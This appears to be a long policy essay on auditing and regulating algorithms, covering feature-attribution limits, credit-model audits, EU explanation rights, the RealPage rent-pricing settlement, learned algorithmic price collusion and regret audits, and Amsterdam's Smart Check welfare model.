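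The result also depends on how the method fills in the inputs it hasn't revealed. The calculation above combined 10 years in a job with 4 years of salary payments, a pair that never occurs in the past loans. Another version of the method fills in only values that occurred with the revealed ones in those loans. For an applicant with 10 years on both counts, revealing either number implies the other, so the prediction jumps from 4 to 10 at the first step and each input gets a share of 3. The shares are the same for every value of a, even a = 1, where the model ignores salary payments and the first version would give them a share of 0.

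Both versions are valid, but the first describes the model's arithmetic and the second describes the correlations in the data. A regulator checking whether a model relies on a proxy for race could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which version they use. A firm that supplies its own explanations can also manipulate them.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

People often use attributions to work out what would happen if an input changed. A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods can be no better than guessing for questions like these.

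Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares always add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for the baseline, like the 3.3 above. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the same share as it would if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another widely used method.

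The theorem also needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption.

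Suppose an inspector wants to use attributions alone to tell models that respond to an input from models that don't. Her sensitivity is the probability that she flags a model that responds, and her specificity is the probability that she clears one that doesn't, both in the worst case. Under the assumptions above,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a regulator's method guarantees a 90% chance of catching a model that responds, it can't guarantee more than a 10% chance of clearing one that doesn't. She could match those guarantees by ignoring the attributions and flagging 90% of models at random.

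For example, suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives a 40% chance of approval at the baseline income of €20,000 and a 60% chance at an applicant's income of €30,000. Any complete attribution method must give her income a share of +20 points. If the chance of approval rises steadily with income, a raise would help her, but if it peaks at 70% at €25,000 and falls from there, a raise would hurt her. The attribution is the same in both cases because it compares her with a distant baseline, while she is asking about incomes close to her own.

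This result covers only the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that attributions usually work. They proved that for one very simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals, and tested whether attributions revealed how the networks responded to moderate changes in an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input being explained sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

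*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related proof that needs only simple functions and a single group of correlated inputs, like the bank's two numbers. It suggests attributing a prediction to groups of inputs rather than to individual inputs. For the applicant with 10 years on both counts, the two numbers would together get a share of 6 whatever the value of a, and probably no one should claim more about them than that.

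Bilodeau and colleagues also describe what remains possible. If a model is linear, the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the question is about a tiny change, the gradient (the slope of the prediction at the applicant's own values) answers it. For larger changes, an inspector can simply run the model many times with different inputs. They give a formula for the chance that n random queries will detect a response to one input:

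1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts as a response, δ is the range over which the input varies, and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. With ε at 0.01, δ at 0.05 and L at 1, five queries have a 92% chance of finding a response, and they never flag a model that doesn't respond. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, and ten inputs need roughly 20,000. A computer can easily run that many on a credit model. But the formula depends on a known limit to the steepness, and the output of models built from decision trees, which are common in lending, can jump from one value to another.

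An inspector with black-box access to a model often doesn't need an explanation of it, but she has to decide exactly which queries to run, and the firm has to let her run them.

### Auditing a complex model with a simple summary

A regulator usually cares less about one applicant than about how a model treats thousands of people, and a rough summary of the model may be enough to show this. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, asked when a regulator should allow complex models and audit them through such summaries, and when it should require models simple enough to understand completely.

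In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions and a regulator also wants something else, such as smaller differences between ethnic groups. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model. It sees only a linear summary, which is the weighted sum of a few variables that comes closest to the model's predictions. It can require the lender to use a simple linear model, whose weights it then controls completely. Or it can allow any model whose summary has the weights that the regulator has chosen. In the second case, the lender's best response is

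final model = regulator's weighted sum + the part of the lender's preferred model that the summary misses

The choice of summary variables therefore matters a great deal. In an example from Blattner and colleagues, a manager scores job applicants by whether they have a college degree and whether their résumés have gaps. The company wants to limit differences between men and women, and the gaps are related to gender. A summary based on degrees might describe the scores best overall, but it would leave the manager free to use the gaps as he likes. The company would do better with a summary based on the gaps. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer, because it covers the variables on which the company and the manager disagree. If the concern is a difference between groups, these are the variables that best predict which group a person belongs to.

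They prove that the regulator should prefer audited complex models if and only if

error in summarising (lender's ideal model − regulator's ideal model) < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model

where each error is the average squared error of the best available summary. Put less formally, complex models are better when the disagreement is easier to describe than a good credit model is.

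To test this in practice, they used about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables, and the models predicted whether the person would default within two years. The complex model used boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and the summaries also used five. No model used ethnicity, which the researchers estimated from names and addresses to measure the differences. They approved everyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

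| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, lender chooses the weights | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator chooses the weights | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, audited with a general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, audited with a targeted summary | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The approval gap is how much more often the model approves applicants from the majority than from minorities. (The paper's introduction reports that the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 points, which doesn't match these detailed results.) The audited complex models had smaller gaps than the simple models and predicted repayment better, so both sides gained from allowing complex models.

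This is a real advantage, but the comparison overstates it. The simple model was weak mainly because it used only five variables. A logistic regression, the formula for the bank's loan model in the first section, had an error of 0.0955 with all the variables, almost as low as the boosted trees. A commercial credit score on its own had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with the targeted audit, although nobody had constrained the score to reduce differences between groups. The result also depends on the measure of fairness. The targeted audit removed the approval gap, but the average predicted chance of repayment was still 4.0 points higher for the majority, compared with 3.5 points under the simple model with the regulator's weights.

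In a second test, the regulator cared about predictions in a recession. Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The complex model with a targeted audit had an error of 0.156 in the recession, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's simple model. But in good times its error was 0.125, higher than the 0.104 of the simple model the lender would have chosen for itself. The assumption about defaults is extreme, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

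The case for auditing complex models is weaker if the two sides disagree strongly, or if their disagreement involves so many variables that no short summary can capture it. The main results also assume that the regulator and the lender know equally well how each variable relates to default. Coglianese, who doubts that agencies could ever tell companies how to design their models, would probably find that assumption optimistic. And the summary describes only the finished model, so it can't show whether the lender used bad labels or left some applicants out of the training data.

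A regulator also needs data on group membership to choose the variables for a targeted summary. With that data, it could measure the approval gap directly before the lender uses the model, as Gillis proposes. The summary adds information about which variables produce the gap and limits how the lender can close it. But if the regulator cares only about the size of the gap, a direct test is simpler and harder to evade.

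Blattner and colleagues have a good argument against waiting for real outcomes. If many borrowers default, a regulator who sees only the defaults can't easily tell whether the lender used a bad model or was unlucky. Lenders that fear fines for bad luck may become too cautious. Blattner and colleagues suggest combining checks before deployment with penalties for bad results afterwards.

### The case for interpretable models

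According to Rudin, regulators do not have to choose between accuracy and transparency. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points table, has a form people can follow, so it needs no separate explanation. Rudin argues that such models are often as accurate as complex ones for data in tables with meaningful columns, and that they should be used for decisions with serious consequences for people.

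The best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned model that predicts an arrest within two years if a person is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The short model also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of the answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

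In 2018 the credit score company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin says interpretable models did as well on the data as black boxes.

Rudin explains these results with the Rashomon set, the group of models that are about equally accurate. If the group contains thousands of different models, at least one of them is probably simple. This argument is plausible but not a proof. Finding the simple model can also be a very hard computing problem, and many organisations have no staff who know how to do it.

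Rudin also objects to explanations in general. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it completely, so every useful explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones. As with the bank's two numbers, an explanation can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS, a model whose scores affected people's freedom. The approximation included race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

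For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes a ban on black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, describes a strict form in which the company must prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. According to the paper, black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. Rudin's milder alternative would require companies only to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

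The strict ban would be hard to enforce. A company can't examine every possible model, so it could show only that it had searched and failed. Legislators would also have to define "interpretable", although Rudin says that no single definition fits all fields, and decide how close two accuracies must be to count as equal. Some of the lenders in the previous section refused to give up even 0.01 on their measure of performance. The reporting duty avoids most of these problems, and an inspector with the data could check a company's report by asking other analysts to build a better model.

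Rudin's disagreement with Blattner and colleagues over credit data is smaller than their conclusions suggest. Blattner and colleagues show that restricting a lender to five variables hurts performance substantially. But their figures also show that a much larger linear model, with 518 weights, loses little, which supports Rudin's view that complex algorithms add little for data of this kind. The main question is whether a model with that many weights is still interpretable. Rudin notes that people can handle only about seven items at once. Even the weights of a small linear model can mislead. In one of the regressions by Blattner and colleagues, an indicator that a card's balance was missing had a weight of 9.50 for predicting default, and an indicator that the same card's credit limit was missing had a weight of −9.49. The indicators are almost certainly near-duplicates, so their weights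 nearly cancel out and neither is meaningful by itself.

Interpretability doesn't guarantee fairness either, as Amsterdam later found with a welfare model. Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of data. There is no known interpretable substitute for a large language model, so researchers study the internals of those models instead.

### What a person is entitled to know

European law gives people a right to an explanation without requiring an interpretable model. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

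The customer complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It claimed that anything more was a trade secret. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, considered the agency's answer sufficient. She went to court again, and a court-appointed expert listed what the agency should disclose. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the scores of other people from the months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

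The CJEU took a different approach. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision that significantly affects them. The court held that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't understand them. The complexity of a model doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. In this case, the agency also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

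The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had owed €1,000 less. SHAP can't reliably answer this kind of question, but the company can by running the model again with different inputs. Rudin has reservations about such explanations, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may not be the easiest for a given person to make. Each explanation also covers only the applicant's own case, so it can't show her whether the model treats people like her worse than others.

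The CJEU held that a company doesn't have to give a customer its secret formula, but can't simply refuse to answer. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. An authority can therefore examine material that the customer never sees, including a formula that would be very useful to an inspector even if it were useless to her as an explanation.

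These rights apply only if the score counts as an automated decision. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that credit agencies may try to present their scores as mere recommendations that leave the decision to the lender. The penalties can be large. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for making unlawful automated decisions and giving insufficient information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

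In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court applied similar principles to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges rejected the bureau's general appeal to trade secrets, said it must explain how it weighs each type of data, and sent four cases back to a court in Dresden. SCHUFA was already replacing the scoring model in question by then, and the rulings got little attention. Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* against dismissing them as outdated, because they also affect how much people will be able to learn about later models.

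## RealPage: a court order that rewrites a rent-pricing algorithm

In May 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina approved an order that specifies which data RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, may train its models on. The order also specifies how old the data must be and how the software may limit price changes. It goes much further than the SCHUFA rulings, which deal with what a company must explain about its model and leave the design to the company.

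### How the software set rents

RealPage is the largest US supplier of revenue management software for apartments. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the case and the settlement, describes how two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management (AIRM) and YieldStar, used competing landlords' data on applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy, taken from the programs that landlords use to run their buildings. Unlike advertised rents, which anyone can look up, the rents tenants pay after discounts are usually private.

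AIRM has three models. AI Demand predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat in a given building. AI Supply I predicts whether a tenant will renew an expiring lease before the landlord has approved a new rent, and AI Supply II makes the same prediction once there is a renewal offer. The software uses these predictions to recommend a price for each group of similar flats, called a floor plan. Suppose 20 leases on two-bedroom flats are about to expire, and the models predict that 12 tenants will renew and 15 other people will apply. That would leave 15 applicants for 8 flats, so the landlord could probably charge more.

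Hand-written rules called guardrails could override this calculation. The software used competitors' rents to work out a price floor and ceiling for each floor plan. According to the Justice Department, it never recommended a rent below the floor but did recommend rents above the ceiling. If the range was $1,500 to $2,000, a building with many empty flats would still get a recommendation of at least $1,500, while a popular one might get $2,200. Another guardrail raised the recommended rent when a floor plan reached its target occupancy.

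The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. They alleged that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information through RealPage, and that by adopting the same software they had also agreed to align how they set rents. They also alleged that RealPage's store of private data had let it monopolise the market for such software. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reported. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that coordination raised rents by an average of $70 a month in buildings that used pricing algorithms. The council was part of the administration that had brought the case, and no court has tested its estimate. RealPage settled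 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025).

### What the judgment requires and what a monitor would inspect

The terms below come from the *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), which the Department of Justice filed with RealPage's consent in November. The department selects a monitor, whom RealPage pays, to check compliance for three years, and it can extend that term by up to 18 months. The monitor has outside-the-box access, as examiners inside banks do, and RealPage may not punish employees for talking to her.

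Under the judgment's most important term, RealPage may no longer use other landlords' nonpublic data during "runtime operation", when the software generates prices. There are two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and its landlord has nothing comparable, RealPage may use data from a building with a different owner. That building must be in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage can't use the same data for the first building's competitors in its own area. RealPage may also make limited use of surveys it collected before 30 September 2024.

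To check this term, the monitor would have to trace every input to its source. She could also change one landlord's private rents in a copy of the system and see whether the recommendations for competitors also change. This test would reveal a forbidden input even if it was missing from the documents. The judgment lists reading the code among her powers, but not running it, so she would have to rely on her general authority to take the steps she needs.

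The rules for training are looser. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from an active lease. If a tenant signed a 15-month lease in January 2025, RealPage couldn't train on its data in February 2026, because the lease would still be running. Once a copy of the database is at least 16 months old, the data in it counts as inactive, even if the lease is still running. The department accepted this exception because only about 7% of US leases last more than a year. RealPage must also retrain any model that used data the judgment forbids.

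The monitor can't verify the age of the training data from a model's weights. She needs the records used in each training run, the dates when landlords entered them and when the leases ended, and evidence that the run produced the model in use. The judgment gives her access to documents showing how the models are trained, and its general clause on access to RealPage's records should cover the data too.

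Another term allows only one model, AI Supply II, to train on other landlords' private rents, because it can't predict the response to a renewal offer without examples of offers. RealPage may not use those rents to calculate a "market rent" or to rank a building against its competitors. To check compliance, the monitor would compare each model's inputs with the code that calculates them, since a programmer could give a market average another name.

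The judgment also lets the three existing models distinguish between states, but not between smaller areas. Future models trained on other landlords' private data are barred from distinguishing between any places within the country. The department reasoned that states are generally larger than the local markets in which it alleged harm, so a statewide model is unlikely to help landlords in one city coordinate.

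The monitor could find a column of postcodes by reading the list of inputs. But the judgment also covers models that "can identify geographic effects", and a model might infer the city from building size or the season in which people move. As Gillis did with the mortgage data, the monitor could try to predict the city from the remaining inputs, then test whether the model uses that information.

The rules on price changes are easier to inspect. If the software limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's, the limit must be the same percentage in both directions, and the landlord must choose it. Landlords must also be able to let recommendations fall below the price floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling. In the example above, a landlord who allows recommendations up to $2,200, or 10% above the ceiling, could also allow them down to $1,350, or 10% below the floor.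 The monitor can check these rules by reading the code and settings, or by running the software with very high and very low demand. Even with symmetrical limits, rents will rise every month if the models predict strong demand every month.

Finally, landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. RealPage may not reward them for accepting one or give its own staff incentives to push acceptance. A feature that accepts prices automatically is still legal if each landlord sets the limits. Most of the evidence on whether RealPage is complying with these rules is outside the software. The monitor would read contracts, sales material and bonus schemes, talk to the advisers who help landlords with pricing, and count the clicks needed to refuse a recommendation. She might also check whether landlords choose their own limits or nearly all keep the same suggested number.

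The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four, and there may be no monitor for much of that time. The department can still inspect the company, and RealPage's compliance officer and general counsel must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The monitor's reports go to the government and generally stay confidential, so tenants and outside researchers may never learn what she found.

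### The objections and the department's reply

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, agreed with the settlement's goals in a comment to the department but doubted that the terms would achieve them.

One objection is that the ban on using competitors' data at runtime doesn't cover what a landlord enters about another landlord's building. In a city with a handful of large landlords, one of them could gather the others' plans and enter them. The judgment forbids RealPage from training its models on this data, contrary to what the institute says, and from passing one landlord's entries on to another. But a landlord could still get a price based on competitors' secrets, which doesn't fit well with the department's statement that prices will depend only on an owner's own private data and public data. Landlords who exchange such information may already be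 breaking antitrust law, but someone would have to detect the exchange.

The institute also found the judgment's central term, "Subject Property," ambiguous. The judgment defines it as a property that RealPage's software prices, and restricts data from properties with other owners. If the term means the one building being priced, the software can't use the private data of any other landlord. If it means every building that RealPage prices, the restriction might cover only landlords who aren't customers, and little would change. The institute thinks the narrower meaning is more likely, and the department's explanation supports it. The judgment also instructs courts to read its terms in light of their purpose, which is to restore competition. RealPage would therefore struggle to defend the broader meaning, but the department could have avoided the problem with a clearer definition.

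A more serious objection is that RealPage can still give all its customers the same pricing rules. The institute imagines RealPage recommending a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord might raise rents by only 10%, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice, and rents would rise without any use of private data. Letting landlords refuse wouldn't prevent this, because a landlord can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The institute would therefore rather measure the gap between recommended and final rents than count acceptances.

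RealPage can also train its models on recent, local data if it is public, and government statistics and property websites provide plenty of it. In a later settlement with Willow Bridge, one of the landlords in the case, the Department of Justice specified that a paid subscription doesn't by itself make information nonpublic. The restrictions on age and geography may therefore constrain RealPage less than they appear to. But public listings don't include the rents tenants finally agreed to, so the restrictions still remove valuable data.

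The department received eight comments. In its response, published in May 2026 as *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, it said it still supported the judgment. It had argued earlier that the settlement would avoid the time, cost and uncertainty of a trial, and that old data and statewide models pose little danger to competition. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that the judge approved the settlement later that month. Under US law, a judge reviewing such a settlement decides only whether it falls within the range of the public interest, so the approval is not a finding that rents will fall.

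No term of the judgment limits rents or requires anyone to measure them. The institute asked the department to track rents in the affected cities and return to court if they stayed too high. The judgment lets the department seek further remedies within five years if it decides the original ones have failed. Rents could be part of the evidence, but the department would need to separate the software's effect from other influences on rents, such as wages and new construction.

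### How independent algorithms learned to keep prices high

Even if RealPage complies fully, landlords' algorithms might arrive at high prices without sharing data or a supplier. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in a simulated market in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two sellers offered similar products that each cost 1 to make. They repeatedly set prices at the same time, and customers bought less from whichever seller charged more.

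Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, p) of the long-run profit from charging price p when the two sellers' last prices were s. After each round it updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [ profit + δ × best Q available in the next round ]

The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old estimates. The discount factor δ, 0.95 in the main experiment, sets how much future profit counts. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices, often at random at first but almost never later on. Neither was programmed with information about the other or about collusion, and the two could communicate only through their prices.

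If both sellers maximised their own profit from a single round, they would charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 on each. The researchers measured where the algorithms ended up between these two points:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. Its average was 0.85 in a representative experiment and roughly 0.7 to 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

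The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the earlier level over the next several rounds. In most cases, the seller that cut its price first lost more in the following rounds than it had gained. The algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, which is how human cartels hold together. If these sellers were landlords, they would satisfy every data rule in the RealPage judgment, because they observed only each other's posted prices.

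The market was very simple, and the algorithms typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price a day, 850,000 rounds would take more than 2,000 years. A company could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the simulation might not resemble its real competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found some evidence from a real market by studying German petrol stations. They inferred from price patterns which stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted an algorithm. This is consistent with learned coordination, though the researchers couldn't see the algorithms.

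*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) proposed banning algorithms that keep prices high by rewarding and punishing competitors. An authority would look for this behaviour in the code, or test the algorithm by feeding it various competitor prices and watching how it responds. Reading the code would reveal very little about a learned table like the one above. Testing is more promising, but the authority would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, because a seller that lowers its price after a rival does may just be trying to keep its customers.

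### Auditing an algorithm by its regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, 2024) proposed an audit that doesn't require anyone to interpret the algorithm. It is based on the idea that a competing seller should make good use of its opportunities to earn more by changing its prices. A cartel member passes up such opportunities by not undercutting the others to win customers.

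The measure is swap regret, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret. Take all the days on which a landlord charged $1,800, and ask whether some other price would have earned more on those days, given what competitors were charging. Repeat this for every price the landlord used, and add up the missed profit. If pₜ is the price in period t, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that period, then over T periods

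swap regret = max over φ of (1/T) Σₜ [ uₜ(φ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here φ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as changing every $1,800 price to $1,700 and leaving the others alone. An algorithm has no swap regret if this number approaches zero as T grows. A weaker standard, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with what the seller would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. A seller who charges too much in summer and too little in winter can meet this weaker standard if no single price would have earned more over the whole year.

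The auditor needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The seller's algorithm therefore has to choose its prices partly at random and record the probability of each. If it charges $1,700 with a probability of 5%, the auditor multiplies the sales on days with that price by 20, counts all other days as zero, and averages over all days. This gives an unbiased estimate of average sales at $1,700. The auditor also doesn't know the seller's costs, so she calculates the regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result. A seller therefore fails only if its regret is too high at every plausible cost.

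The sellers in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues would fail this audit because each could have earned more in a given round by undercutting the other, and the audit does not account for the punishment that would have followed. Landlords who followed the same inflated recommendations would also fail, whether the data behind them was public or private. In many standard economic models, prices end up near the competitive level if all sellers pass.

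Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) developed the audit further in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. Under the original version, an algorithm had to give every possible price some chance of being chosen, which loses money if some of those prices are obviously bad. The new version allows gaps in the data, and the auditor assumes the highest regret compatible with the data observed. They also showed that a competitor can manipulate an algorithm that meets only the weaker standard into charging high prices.

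The test's proponents concede that a seller can pass it by overstating its costs, so a regulator would have to decide which costs are reasonable for the industry. This would be difficult for apartments, where the main cost of renting out a unit today is losing the chance to rent it to someone else next month, perhaps for more. Few leases are signed in any single building, so collecting enough data could also take years.

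### High prices without threats or shared data

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, including Aaron Roth of the Brookings report, describes a different problem, in which one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm and a competitor then chooses a pricing policy to exploit it. They proved that prices end up near the monopoly level even if the competitor draws its prices from fixed probabilities, without reacting to anything, as long as this policy earns at least as much as choosing prices at random.

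A small example shows how this can happen. Two sellers, Anna and Ben, have no costs and charge whole euros. One customer arrives each day and buys from the cheaper seller, at any price up to €10. Under ordinary competition, prices would fall to about €1. But suppose Ben tosses a coin every morning to choose between charging €10 and €5. If Anna charges €4, she always makes the sale and earns €4 a day. If she charges €9, she sells on half the days and averages €4.50 a day, so her algorithm learns to charge €9. Ben sells at €5 on the other days and averages €2.50 a day. The customer pays €7 on average.

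Anna's algorithm has no swap regret, because no other price would earn her more against Ben's coin. Ben makes no threats, since his prices don't depend on hers. Anna doesn't need to see his prices, because she can learn from her own sales. Neither a ban on algorithms that punish competitors nor a ban on using competitors' data would affect this market.

The regret audit would pass Anna and fail Ben, who could have earned €8 a day by always charging €8 while Anna charged €9. The audit works here if the regulator applies it to every seller, but applying it to only some could leave prices high. It may also seem odd to fail Ben for a sensible policy, since Anna's algorithm would soon learn to undercut him if he started charging €8 every day. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that such a pair of strategies can be stable, meaning that neither seller can gain by switching algorithms. They conclude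 that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without threats.

### Bans on shared pricing software

Some critics of the RealPage settlement want to ban this kind of software instead of adjusting its inputs. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". McQuade (2025) argues that waiting for courts to adapt existing antitrust law case by case is also unsatisfactory.

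In October 2025, New York state passed a ban on software that collects information from several landlords and uses it to recommend rents. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law restricts lawful speech because it also covers public data. Colorado's legislature had passed a ban earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it, RISMedia reported. In Bisnow's *RealPage Is Ready To Hit Back In The Fight Over Rent Pricing*, a lawyer for RealPage said that lawsuits would determine where governments were "overstepping without proof".

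Such a ban is easier to enforce than the judgment because an inspector only has to show that the software takes in several landlords' information and recommends rents. It also addresses the objection that RealPage can give competing landlords the same pricing rules. But landlords lose a tool that may sometimes lower rents. The American Antitrust Institute cites a study by Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) in which wider use of pricing algorithms was associated with faster price cuts when demand was weak. A ban on shared software would also still allow each landlord to buy or build a separate algorithm that learns from its own sales, as Anna's does.

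## Amsterdam's welfare model: careful design and an unfair result

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, an algorithm for picking out welfare applications to investigate, and voluntarily set strict limits on it. The Dutch public was then learning that the national government had used an algorithm's risk profiles to look for childcare benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use such an algorithm fairly, and it let three news organisations examine the result, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes.

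When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city official in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city planned to use a model called Smart Check for the caseworker's first decision, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The model's flags would only be advisory. According to the city's description in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

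### A model that officials could read

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which resembles the scorecards that lenders used in the 1970s, except that the computer learns the points. The model has a separate table for each input. To score an applicant, it looks up her value in each table and adds up the numbers:

sum = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

The formula from the first section's loan model then turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In the loan model, each input had a single weight, so a higher income always pushed the prediction in the same direction. Here each f is a table, so the points can rise, fall and rise again as the input increases. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation of a software library for such models, explains how training fills in the tables. The computer makes a tiny correction to each input's table in turn and repeats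 the cycle many times. Because each correction is tiny, the order of the inputs doesn't matter. The method can also add tables for pairs of inputs if they improve accuracy.

Suppose b is −0.3 and an applicant gets 0.4 points for having three registered addresses, 0.3 for an earlier welfare application, −0.1 for her small savings and nothing for the rest. Her points and b add up to 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged everyone above 0.56, so it would flag her. An official could tell her exactly why, because these points are the model's actual calculation, unlike a feature attribution. With one address, worth −0.2 points, she would have scored 0.43.

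Smart Check's 15 inputs included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which could act as proxies. It dropped age after objections from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warned that bias often comes from models that use sensitive information such as age or gender, and Smart Check used neither.

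An inspector could not tell from the fifteen tables whether the model would treat migrants unfairly. The tables show how much having three addresses counts against an applicant, but not which people have three addresses or how often their applications are in order.

### Learning from past investigations

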